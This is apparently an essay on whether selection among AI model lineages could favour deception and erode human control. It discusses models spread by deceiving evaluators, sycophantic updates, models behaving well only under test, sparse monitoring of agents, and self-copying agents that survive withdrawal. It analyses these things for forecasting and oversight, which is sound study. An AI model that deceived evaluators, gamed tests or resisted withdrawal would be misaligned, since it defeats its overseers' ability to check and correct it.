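Suppose program A has a fitness of 2, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After three generations, A's line has grown to 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 and B's to 1 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

| Generations | Size of A's line | Size of B's line | B's share of the two |
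|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 43% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 53% |
| 5 | 2 | 5.06 | 72% |
| 10 | 2 | 38.4 | 95% |

Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent. It is 1 for A and 1.5 for B, so B's line eventually outgrows A's, even though a comparison after one generation would favor A. A program's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes all of the program's descendants. When every program in the tree has a well-defined exponent, only branches that keep the founding program's exponent can hold a lasting share of the population. Other branches may flourish for many generations before they dwindle.

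Hintze's failed population is an extreme example of the same principle. The mutant that took 99 of the 100 parent places was the fittest model of its generation under the selection rule, but its line soon ended.

### Locked copies

Harris's remedy for lineages that design worse and worse successors is a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself.

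Suppose a program with a fitness of 1.8 designs successors with a fitness of 0.5. Without locking, the line loses its high fitness. If one successor in ten is a locked copy, those copies multiply by 1.8 every generation and eventually outnumber all programs that multiply more slowly. If every program has some fixed chance of producing locked copies and fitness has a ceiling, locked copies of the fittest programs eventually make up almost the whole population.

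Perfect copying also took over in Hintze's twelve frozen populations, but none of Hintze's weight-copying populations came close to a perfect score in the game. One reason for the difference from Harris's model is that its equations track proportions in an unlimited population, where a rare improvement never disappears by chance, as it easily can in a population of 100.

Developers can use locking by keeping old versions as candidates for release. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025 when it restored the earlier GPT-4o. But a locked copy preserves whatever its evaluators rewarded, including traits they did not mean to reward. Harris also notes that if a single badly misaligned program could cause a catastrophe, the expected harm could remain enormous even when average fitness is high and nearly all programs are excellent. If fitness has no ceiling, large numbers of very unfit programs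 can keep reappearing despite the locked copies.

### When deception raises fitness

In Harris's model, selection can favour deception alongside usefulness and, with locked copies, push both towards their maximum.

In an invented example, usefulness adds up to 1.5 to a program's fitness and deception adds up to 0.5. The best honest program has a fitness of 1.5, while an equally useful deceiver can reach 2. The deceiver's line then grows by a third more than the honest line in each generation, so its relative size increases almost eighteenfold in ten generations.

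Either of two changes to the example would reverse this. If a program had to sacrifice more than 0.5 of its usefulness to become a good deceiver, the honest line would win. Harris excludes this possibility by assuming that programs can approach both maximums at once. Evaluators might also catch some deceivers and give them no computing power. If they caught a fraction $c$ in each generation, a deceiver's expected fitness would be $2(1-c)$, which is below 1.5 when $c$ is more than 25%. Catching that many would keep deception from spreading in this example, provided that the survivors did not become harder to catch.

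Harris's model has no such contest between deceivers and evaluators. People do not change the rules in response to what they see, and programs do not change their designs in response to people or to one another. Programs can't communicate or form alliances. The model's tree structure also rules out merging and borrowing between programs, although developers of real models do both. Harris calls the model extremely simplified and its conclusions provisional.

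Deception spreads in this model even though people control all the computing power, which makes it a breeder setting. The model supports the possibility behind claim 4, that selection can outrun correction, without requiring claim 5. As a remedy, Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests. Programs would then gain nothing by misleading people, but they could still find ways to score well without doing what the tests were meant to measure.

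### How near is an ecosystem setting?

In a 2026 exchange in PNAS, Boudry agreed with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat, but thought they had overstated how close it was. They disagreed in particular about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an existing program that keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues argued that such techniques bring AI closer to an ecosystem setting. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objected that people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents reproduce. In Harris's terms, a machine designs the successors while people still set their fitness. This is still a breeder setting, although the people running it understand less about what they breed.

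Open weights were another point of dispute. Müller and colleagues argue that when thousands of users and hobbyists can cheaply copy and modify models, the result looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry answers that these people are still breeders, however many there are. Countless farmers and dog owners produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds without any central plan, and because they wanted different things, they bred for different traits. He thinks such variety makes it less likely that AI systems will all become selfish.

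Boudry is probably right about the typical model, but a dangerous lineage would not have to be typical. The more breeders there are, the more likely it is that one of them will want something harmful. The thousands of published models without safety training show that some breeders remove safeguards on purpose. Boudry accepts that malicious people may breed harmful AI, but attributes the harm to their intentions rather than to blind evolution. This distinction matters a great deal for deciding who is responsible, though less to the people such a system harms.

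The two sides also disagree about whether selecting for intelligence weakens control. Boudry points out that programmers have improved chess programs for decades, far beyond human ability, without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while an agent with computer access can write and run code.

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues appealed to the precautionary principle. They argue that policy should address the worst outcome experts consider possible, and some experts think AI could lead to the collapse of human society. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that this principle ignores the harm of doing without a technology. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from air pollution. He concedes that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the principle, makes an exception for catastrophic and irreversible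 risks.

Boudry also denies that today's models deceive in the biological sense. A moth's disguise evolved because it helped the moth's ancestors survive, but he says a deployed model's future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is largely true within a single conversation but less true across successive versions, because evaluators and users influence which candidate a company releases. GPT-4o's sycophantic update reached the public partly because test users liked it, and a version that misled them could be released for the same reason. *What Does AI Want?* does not discuss the self-copying tests, which are the most direct evidence Müller and colleagues offer that the danger is near.

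Part of the dispute depends on how long a generation lasts. Boudry expects a drive for self-preservation to need thousands or even millions of generations of blind selection. Hintze's fastest lineage went through 107 generations in 75 minutes, and at that pace a million would take about 16 months. At Qwen3-0.6B's pace of two days per generation, a million would take more than 5,000 years. Boudry's estimate is therefore reassuring about large models that must train their own offspring, but much less reassuring about tiny ones. Hintze warns that someone could already select a small replicator for a harmful task. The calculation would also change if large models found a faster way to reproduce with variation.

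Boudry expects that even if AI systems did go feral, the result would be a long arms race rather than the end of the world. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been in such a race for decades without a true catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research is more pessimistic in its account of the April paper, arguing that an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive.

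Boudry wants to ban the release of self-replicating agents, as do Müller and colleagues, who also call for centralised human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". Boudry's ban would not affect today's open models, but complete central control is hard to reconcile with letting anyone copy and modify them.

### Who designs new models

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, contains one of the few direct measurements of how much AI contributes to designing its successors. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

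IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology-news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude examined how each kind of task was done, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude counted as "leading" a task if it did most of the work from general instructions while a person supervised. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

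The estimate depends on one Claude model judging the work of others, so the exact percentage is uncertain. But a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss for that reason, unless the judging became much more lenient.

Claude is also making more of the choices that direct research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports another internal experiment, which compared how Claude and human researchers chose the next step at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

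These figures concern the design of successors, which Harris's model assigns to the programs. They do not measure who decides which models get computing power and which ones the company releases or shuts down. Claude could lead all of the design work while people still made those decisions. But people can make them well only if they understand what they are approving, and they can inspect only a little of what the agents do.

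According to Anthropic's figures, an automated monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and human reviewers see only the 50 or so with the highest priority. This may be a sensible way to use people's time, but it makes human control depend heavily on other automated systems detecting what matters.

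Anthropic describes a future in which AI develops its own successors without people. In that scenario, misaligned behaviour that was rare at first could become more common and harder to understand until people lost control, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In the experiments on repeated fine-tuning, whether traits grew depended mainly on the training method. The researchers chose that method, so the results don't show what would happen if a model chose the method.

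### Who can withdraw a model

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company said it could comply only by disabling the models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

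A government order stopped all public use of two leading models for almost three weeks. This is strong evidence that people still control the spread of closed models, at least when the models run on computers that a cooperative company controls. The order was not a response to a model that resisted withdrawal, so it did not test whether people could stop one that had copied itself elsewhere. Anthropic only had to switch off a service, which it could later switch back on.

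Users, as well as governments, influence such decisions. OpenAI, for example, brought back GPT-4o after users protested its removal. A company can have full technical control over a model and still find that control difficult to use.

Nobody can recall open weights in this way. A developer can stop offering a model and a website can delete it, but neither can remove the copies people have already downloaded. If a government had issued the June order against a popular Qwen model, it could have restricted new downloads and commercial services within its reach, but existing copies would have kept working.

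People can still control a model's reproduction after its developer loses the power to recall it. A weight file does nothing until someone runs it, and nearly all derivatives exist because a person decided to make them. But control has passed from one developer to many people, none of whom can stop the others. If a copy became able to reproduce with variation on its own, no central authority could withdraw it.

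### Claims 4 and 5

For claim 4, Harris shows that selection can favour deception even while people allocate all the computing power. This result comes from a simplified model and depends on how often evaluators catch deceivers and how they respond. The growing share of AI-led research could increase or reduce developers' control. Developers can use AI agents to find and correct faults faster, as Anthropic did when its agents trained ten failures out of small models. But they may also come to approve changes they don't fully understand, and the transmission term would then reflect their intentions less and less.

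The evidence does not support claim 5 as a description of AI today. Companies and governments can still withdraw closed models, people choose which open models to modify, and large models cannot yet evolve by training their own offspring. Human control is strongest over closed models on a company's own computers and weakest over open weights, where it depends on the separate choices of everyone who has a copy. Self-copying removes one practical barrier to an ecosystem setting. The larger barrier is producing heritable variation at an affordable cost, which Hintze achieved only in models too small to do much else.

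## Which observations would confirm or undercut the forecasts

The forecasts concern the long run, but most records of AI systems cover three years or less. Evolutionary biologists have longer records. Some have checked how well short-term selection predicts what a population looks like much later, and the results vary widely between organisms.

### Finches on a changing island

Peter and Rosemary Grant studied the medium ground finch and the cactus finch on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major (*Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches*, 2002). Every year they measured birds and recorded which survived. They predicted a trait's average in the next generation by multiplying the strength of selection by the trait's heritability, a measure of how strongly offspring resemble their parents. Ten such predictions for beak size and shape had a correlation of 0.83 with the observed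 results.

Predictions of how the medium ground finch would evolve failed over decades because selection kept changing direction. A drought in 1976 and 1977 favoured plants with large, tough seeds, which only birds with unusually large beaks could eat. Heavy rain in 1983 favoured plants with small, soft seeds, and smaller-beaked birds did better. According to the review *Fluctuating selection*, beak depth was roughly back where it had started within a few years.

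By 2001, both finch species differed markedly from their 1973 averages in body size and beak shape, and the Grants conclude that nobody could have predicted this at the start. If they had stopped after ten years, which is more than twice as long as ChatGPT has existed, they would have found only one change, in the beak size of the medium ground finch.

Some of the change in the cactus finch came from interbreeding with the medium ground finch. A few hybrids mated with cactus finches, which made the average beak blunter and helped double the variation in beak shape. AI lineages also mix when developers merge models or train one on another's output. Measuring selection within one family of models would miss traits that arrive from outside it.

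*Increasing our ability to predict contemporary evolution* (Nosil, Flaxman and colleagues, 2020) compares the finches with a stick insect that comes in striped and plain forms. Past beak measurements account for only about 14% of the variation in later ones, compared with about 90% for the insects' colour patterns. Biologists understand how drought selects for large beaks, but they can't forecast the droughts. In the insects, the rarer form has an advantage, probably because birds look for the common one, so the proportions swing back and forth regularly. Something similar could happen with AI if evaluators search hardest for the most common kinds of deception. A fall in one kind might then predict a rise in another.

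### Bacteria in a constant environment

Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* is the best case for long-range prediction. Its 12 populations share a common ancestor and live in identical flasks. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium with a limited supply of glucose, and the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. At that rate, 60,000 generations take about 25 years.

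In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves for average fitness $w$ after $t$ generations, relative to the ancestor. One was a hyperbola, which levels off at about 1.70, and the other was a power law, which rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling:

$$w_{\text{hyperbola}} = 1+\frac{0.7007\,t}{t+4431} \qquad\qquad w_{\text{power}} = (1+0.00515\,t)^{0.0950}$$

A power law fitted only to early data, such as the first 20,000 generations, accurately predicted the later gains, while a hyperbola fitted to the same data underestimated them. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new competitions with samples from nine of the populations (*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, 2015).

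| Generations | Gain predicted by the hyperbola | Gain predicted by the power law | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The last 10,000 generations are the real test, because the original curves were fitted without them. The power law's predictions for those generations were too low, but by an amount that chance could explain. The hyperbola's predictions clearly failed.

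Prediction worked because the environment stayed constant and the researchers had replicate populations, which let them separate what usually happens from accidents. One of the 12 populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the medium that neither the ancestor nor the other 11 could use. The curve predicted how fast average fitness would rise, but not this new trait. Similarly, a good forecast of how quickly chatbots will get better at winning users would not show whether they will do it by being accurate or by flattering people.

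AI markets lack both a constant environment and replicates. Prices, laws, default settings and users' expectations keep changing, and a single government order in June 2026 took two leading models off the market for almost three weeks. The market has also run only once. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* points out that biologists have the same difficulty with wild populations, whose history nobody can replicate. Different countries and platforms are poor substitutes for replicates, since their users choose among many of the same models and read much of the same news. The arithmetic markets of Pilgrim and colleagues did have a constant payment rule and ten runs per condition, so their results should be repeatable, but real buyers may not reward models the way that rule does.

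AI researchers could also copy the bacterial experiment's practice of preserving samples for later comparison. Lenski's group freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them, so it can test bacteria from different decades against the same opponent. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) describes competitions among AI agents with different system prompts. It explains that scores against current rivals rank the agents but can't show whether the whole population has improved, so the experimenters also test agents against a panel that they freeze at the start.

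Market share and Arena ratings have the same weakness because both compare each model with its current rivals. Tracking sycophancy over ten years would require the same test conversations, the same judge and continued access to old models. Models with open weights can be saved and tested again later, but outsiders lose access to a closed model when its developer retires it.

The prompt experiment raises another difficulty, which is that a population's average can rise simply because selection discards the worst of the original variants. This kind of change stops once the best original variant has taken over. Descendants more flattering than any model in the starting population would be better evidence that selection is building up a trait.

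### Short-term change that does not accumulate

Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues (2011), in *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts*, combined nearly 8,000 measurements of body size in mammals, birds, lizards and snakes, taken from historical studies, fossils and comparisons of living species. Body size often changed quickly over short periods, but over intervals of less than a million years these changes stayed within limits and did not accumulate. Lasting divergence appeared only over longer intervals. The best-fitting model had small fluctuations and rare large bursts, and Uyeda and colleagues interpret the bursts as permanent changes in the conditions to which animals adapt.

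If AI evolves in rare bursts, several years of stable behaviour would not rule out a sudden change later, and a rapid change this year would not imply a trend. The comparison with biological evolution is loose, because developers can redesign a model in months rather than wait for a burst.

Biologists have long noticed that evolution looks slower when they measure it over longer periods. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, show that much of this pattern comes from arithmetic. A rate is an amount of change $d$ divided by a time $t$, so

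$$\log(\text{rate}) = \log d - \log t$$

Even if the amount of change is unrelated to the time elapsed, the rate of change falls in inverse proportion to that time. In six datasets, including the one on body size, variation in time alone explained more than 99% of the relationship between rate and time. De Lisle and Svensson therefore recommend plotting the accumulated change rather than the rate. When they did this for body size, they still found a significant break in the pattern, so their criticism does not overturn the finding that short-term changes do not accumulate.

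Studies of AI can mistake a short-term change for a trend. Keough's sycophancy scores for Gemini models rose in one generation and fell back in the next. Anyone who had calculated a rate from the first two generations would have predicted a steep climb. Total change from a fixed starting point is a better measure of a trend.

Some biological evidence is more favorable to long-range prediction. *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* cites several studies in which the traits that vary most within present-day populations also evolved fastest over very long periods. *Conserved wing shape variation across biological scales* notes that the reason is still unclear. For AI, the pattern suggests paying most attention to traits that already differ widely among models, though nobody has tested whether it holds outside biology.

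### How far ahead to forecast

Biologists are good at forecasting which variants will spread over weeks or months. In *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*, Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024) reconstructed the data available on dates throughout 2022, made forecasts from them, and compared these with what followed. Their simplest model assumes that each variant of the virus has a fixed growth advantage. The calculation of Qwen's monthly growth advantage over its rivals rests on the same assumption.

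In countries with good data, the median error after 30 days was about 0.6 percentage points. The mean error was about 6 points because a few forecasts were badly wrong. For the United States it was 6.3 points, compared with 13.1 for a naive method that assumed the latest week's shares would not change. New variants were the hardest to forecast because estimates of their advantage often took several weeks to settle. *Towards evolutionary predictions* (Wortel, Agashe and colleagues, 2022) reports that influenza forecasts are useful for up to about a year.

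OpenRouter's weekly records would allow the same exercise. Researchers could hide the data after a certain date, forecast each model's share from its past growth, price and ability, and then check whether adding a sycophancy score made the forecasts more accurate. If the score repeatedly helped, on dates and platforms not used to build the forecast, this would support claim 2, that differences in spread depend on traits. The direction of the effect would also be evidence on claim 3, that unwanted traits are among those that spread.

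Wortel and colleagues warn that predictions can be too general to prove wrong. They describe a prediction by what it covers, how far ahead it extends, how precise it is and how surprising it would be. "Selfish AI systems will prevail in the long run" has no date and doesn't specify what to measure. A testable version might be that, among chatbots of similar price and ability, those that score higher on a fixed sycophancy test in 2027 will have gained users at the expense of the others by the end of 2029.

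The deadline should depend on generations as well as years. In the mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the alignment that people observe early on may differ considerably from the alignment that selection eventually sustains. One of the paper's illustrations runs for 200 generations of AI. At GPT-4o's pace of five major updates a year, 200 generations would take 40 years. If AI systems designed their successors within minutes, as Hendrycks imagines, 200 generations could pass in a day. Good behaviour today is therefore weak evidence against the forecast, but forecasters who use this argument should state how many generations of good behaviour would change their minds.

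### Evidence that can tell the difference

An observation supports a forecast only if it is more probable when the forecast is true than when it is false. Many observations that fit a forecast fail this test. For example, fitness gains in Lenski's bacteria slow down over time, but this alone is weak evidence that mutations interfere with one another. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that models without any direct interactions between mutations can produce a similar slowdown.

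Bayes' theorem shows how much an observation $E$ should change the probability of a claim $C$:

$$P(C\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(E\mid C)\,P(C)+P(E\mid \text{not } C)\,\bigl(1-P(C)\bigr)}$$

Suppose someone gives claim 4, that developers' corrections are weaker than selection, a 30% chance. Within a year, another company releases an update that makes its chatbot noticeably more flattering. The probability of this happening might be 0.8 if claim 4 is true and 0.5 if it is false, since companies that correct their models well also make mistakes. The release then raises the probability of claim 4 to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.35), or about 41%.

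Suppose instead that several developers train the same unwanted trait out of their models, but it returns in later versions from all of them as they compete for users. This outcome might have a probability of 0.6 if claim 4 is true and 0.05 if it is false. The new probability of claim 4 is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.035), or about 84%.

| Observation | Probability if claim 4 is true | Probability if it is false | Claim 4 after seeing it | Claim 4 after looking and not seeing it |
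|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another flattering update | 0.8 | 0.5 | 41% | 15% |
| A removed trait returns at several developers | 0.6 | 0.05 | 84% | 15% |

These probabilities are invented, and people will disagree about them. But they illustrate why the returning trait is much stronger evidence than the flattering update, even though it is less likely to occur. The returning trait is 12 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, while the flattering update is only 1.6 times as probable.

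Five independent reports of flattering updates would raise the probability from 30% to about 82%, almost as much as the returning trait would. But such reports are rarely independent. Several companies may have copied the same training method, and journalists have looked harder for flattery since the GPT-4o episode, so five reports might share one cause and deserve little more weight than a single report.

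Hendrycks's full conclusion needs all five claims to be true, so strong evidence against any one of them would defeat it. Confirming it is harder, because strong evidence for one claim leaves the other four open. If the claims were independent, each would need a probability of about 79% for the full conclusion to reach 30%.

### Tests for the five claims

| Claim | What to measure | Support | Evidence against | Main confounder |
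|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lewontin's conditions hold | The same behavioural tests on parents, children and siblings in many model families | Children of flattering models flatter more than comparable children of other models, over several generations | The resemblance disappears among models whose makers used the same software and data | Shared tools and training data make relatives alike without inheritance |
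| 2. Spread depends on traits | Growth of versions that match in price, size, ability and release date | A trait improves forecasts of growth on several platforms | Traits add nothing once price and distribution are in the forecast | Default settings and bundled products |
| 3. Unwanted traits spread | Growth of versions with more flattery or deception, compared with matched rivals | Worse-behaved versions gain share | Better-behaved versions steadily gain share | Warmth or skill that goes with the unwanted trait |
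| 4. Selection outweighs correction | The trait before and after each correction, and over several later releases | A removed trait returns at several developers as they compete for users | The trait stays low although versions that have it would win users | Models that behave well only when they recognise a test |
| 5. People are losing control over which systems multiply | Copies that start without human approval, and how many survive attempts to stop them | Lineages keep spreading and changing after their operators try to withdraw them | Agents do more on their own, but operators can still find and stop every copy | A person who secretly runs the copies |

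People should decide what counts as "steadily" before they look at the data. If shares changed only by chance, a group of better-behaved models would gain in roughly half of all quarters. It would gain in at least six of eight quarters about 14% of the time, so that result would be weak evidence of a real trend. It would gain in all eight only about 0.4% of the time.

A long run of such gains would count against Hendrycks's argument, especially if buyers could see how the models behaved and chose them for it. He assumes that a careless agent has more profitable options than a careful one, but if customers reliably paid extra for the careful one, competition would favor careful agents. The result would conflict less with the argument of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, whose main concern is what happens after people stop choosing.

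Deception that grew over many generations while developers tried to select against it would count against Boudry and Friederich's forecast. A relapse at one company would not be enough, because it could be an accident. If three developers each had an independent 20% chance of an accidental relapse, all three would relapse by accident only 0.8% of the time. The relapses would not be independent if the developers had trained on text from the same model, which could have passed the trait to all of them. Investigators would have to rule that out before attributing the relapses to users' preferences.

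Cowen expects unhappy customers to stop buying. Researchers could test this by following chatbot subscribers for a year or two and recording how their friendships and decisions turned out and whether they renewed. If people whose chatbot had measurably harmed them renewed as often as everyone else, consumer choice would be a poor safeguard. If they cancelled more often, Cowen would be right even about personal advice, where his argument looks weakest.

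A clean safety record is weak evidence about rare disasters, a point Müller and colleagues make about testing in general. If 10,000 independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and at that rate more than 300,000 would have been failures. Claims 4 and 5 therefore need tests designed to provoke failures, as well as long periods without any.

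### Rana and Singh's assessment

Rana and Singh argued in July 2026 that regulators can't govern the difference between breeder and ecosystem settings until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose a five-part assessment of whether an agent and the system around it can create new instances, pass on changes, produce variation, undergo selection and act on the outside world. They count benchmarks, user engagement and the ability to evade controls among the selection pressures.

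Assessing the whole system is better than testing one model at a time, because a model can pass every test at release and still become part of a population that changes afterwards. Rana and Singh also make a good point about deception, which matters more if deceptive variants can persist, combine and spread between deployments.

Their example of an urgent case is Continual Harness, a method that lets an agent rewrite its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run, and that can also update the underlying model. This method has persistence and variation. But a single agent changing over time is learning, and it becomes a lineage only when copies of it differ and spread at different rates.

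Used as a screening test, the five properties would flag too many systems. A commercial assistant with memory and a web browser, whose company tracks user engagement, already has several of them. The letter does not explain how strong each property must be or whether all five must be present, so it does not yet supply the thresholds it calls for. It also has no direct question about who decides which versions to keep, although this separates a breeder setting from an ecosystem setting. Harris expects people to keep allocating computing power at first, so an assessor could ask what share AI systems allocate without human approval.

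Researchers can combine the properties into one number, as epidemiologists do for infections. An infection spreads only if each case causes, on average, more than one new case, and a self-copying agent spreads only if each copy produces, on average, more than one working copy that survives long enough to copy itself. Suppose each copy starts three more, half of them work, and operators remove 80% of the working ones before they can copy themselves. The average is 3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so the lineage dies out. If operators removed only 60%, the average would be 0.6, and the lineage would still die out. If each copy started ten more, with the same 60% removal, the average would be 2, and the lineage would double every generation. Researchers could use a sandbox to estimate how many copies an agent starts and what fraction of them work, but they would need drills on real systems to estimate the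 removal rate.

Rana and Singh propose more concrete conditions for release. An agent could not buy cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Its variants would carry digital signatures that the developer could revoke, independent logs would record risky actions, and developers would decide on shutdown tests in advance. Most of these rules are easy to check on a cooperative company's computers. Signatures would do little to control models with open weights, because anyone with a copy can run it on a machine that doesn't check signatures.

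Their lineage records would cover system prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges, reward models and settings. These records would do more for the study of AI evolution than any other measure in the proposal, but the list omits variants that developers rejected and teacher models whose output they use for training. Researchers need to compare the rejected variants with the survivors to learn what selection favoured. They also need to know the teacher models, because experiments on subliminal learning have shown that a model can acquire hidden traits from a teacher's output. Records of agents' memories would contain users' private information, so outside access would need limits.

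Thresholds work best when people have agreed on the response beforehand. *From capability uplift to capability governance*, a paper on AI and biological risks, describes an "if–then" strategy from the US National Academies that ties each observable development to an evaluation and a response. For example, if AI agents can turn a biological goal into laboratory work, evaluators check whether the agents can order materials or only suggest steps, and the response may include requiring human approval for such orders. A similar rule for evolvability could be that if an agent starts a copy of itself without approval, the operator suspends the agent's access to cloud services until evaluators have measured whether the copy inherits the agent's changes.

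### What only companies can measure

Outsiders can already test open models, count their derivatives and follow part of the market through OpenRouter. But claims 3 and 4 depend on information that developers seldom publish. Developers know which candidate versions they rejected, how those versions scored on behavioural tests, and how test users responded to them. They also know how many people return to each version, which users chose it, which users the company moved to it, and which models generated the training data.

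Data on the rejected candidates matter most. Suppose a company tries ten versions of a chatbot, finds that users strongly prefer the three most flattering, and discards those three for safety reasons. The public record would contain only seven fairly restrained versions, all similarly popular. An outsider would conclude that users don't care about flattery, although the company had measured a strong preference for it and overruled it.

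Independent auditors could collect the necessary data without companies having to publish conversations or trade secrets. For each candidate, an auditor could record its score on a fixed set of behavioural tests, the difference in return visits compared with the current version, and whether the company released it. Averages over many candidates would be enough to estimate the selection term of the Price equation and to show how often developers act against selection. Auditors would have to collect these figures for every candidate, since companies that chose which ones to report could leave out embarrassing cases.

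Claim 5 is hard to test because outsiders don't have logs of what agents do inside companies. They can't see how many agents start other agents, how long the new ones run, or how often attempts to stop one fail. Shutdown drills would supply some of this data, particularly if the people running them did not know in advance where all the copies were.

### Warnings that change the outcome

People who act on a correct forecast can prevent the event it describes. Wortel and colleagues call the deliberate steering of evolution "evolutionary control", and give the example of doctors choosing antibiotic combinations to keep bacteria from becoming resistant. If resistance then fails to appear, the warning was not wrong.

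Developers may respond to warnings about AI, as OpenAI did when it began testing for sycophancy. If ChatGPT is no more flattering in 2030 than it is today, that alone will not show whether the warnings were wrong or led developers to prevent the problem.

A year without a noticeable rise in a harmful trait is weaker evidence against the forecast if warnings lead developers to prevent some of these rises. Suppose the probability of a rise within a year is 0.8 if the forecast is true and 0.1 if it is false. If the forecast starts with a probability of 30%, a year without a rise lowers it to about 9%. If warnings lead developers to prevent half of these rises, the probabilities of a rise become 0.4 and 0.05, and a year without one lowers the forecast's probability only to about 21%.

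Forecasters could abuse this argument, because anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning worked. They should have to show that the selection pressure existed, for instance with A/B tests in which users preferred the harmful version, and that a specific correction removed the trait. They would also have to accept that successful correction, while compatible with claim 3, that unwanted traits have an advantage, would count against claim 4, that developers can't keep up.

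Correction can also change what selection favours. Wortel and colleagues explain that vaccination against COVID-19 reduces infections but increases selection for variants that escape immunity. Similarly, if every developer trained its models to pass the same public test for sycophancy, the flattery that survived would tend to be the kind the test misses, so scores would improve while users' experience stayed the same. Evaluators could check for this by keeping some tests secret and adding new ones, while leaving part of the set unchanged so they could compare results across years.

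Müller and colleagues want regulators to act before the risks become obvious. They compare the situation with the years before COVID-19, when scientists already knew how new diseases reach people and stricter rules could have restricted those routes. How much evidence justifies a measure depends on the burden it imposes as well as the probability of the danger. Lineage records and shutdown drills impose so little burden that a modest probability is enough to justify them. A ban on open weights would need a stronger case because it would also stop a great deal of useful work.

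If developers correct a fault early, the forecast becomes harder to test unless researchers still have uncorrected cases for comparison. Such cases include traits that nobody has tested for and derivative systems whose makers never adopted the large developers' safeguards. If developers introduced a correction at different times, researchers could compare those that had adopted it with those that had not. A company could also keep some users on an uncorrected version, but it would struggle to justify exposing them to a known fault, so simulated customers and populations of agents are better suited to that experiment.
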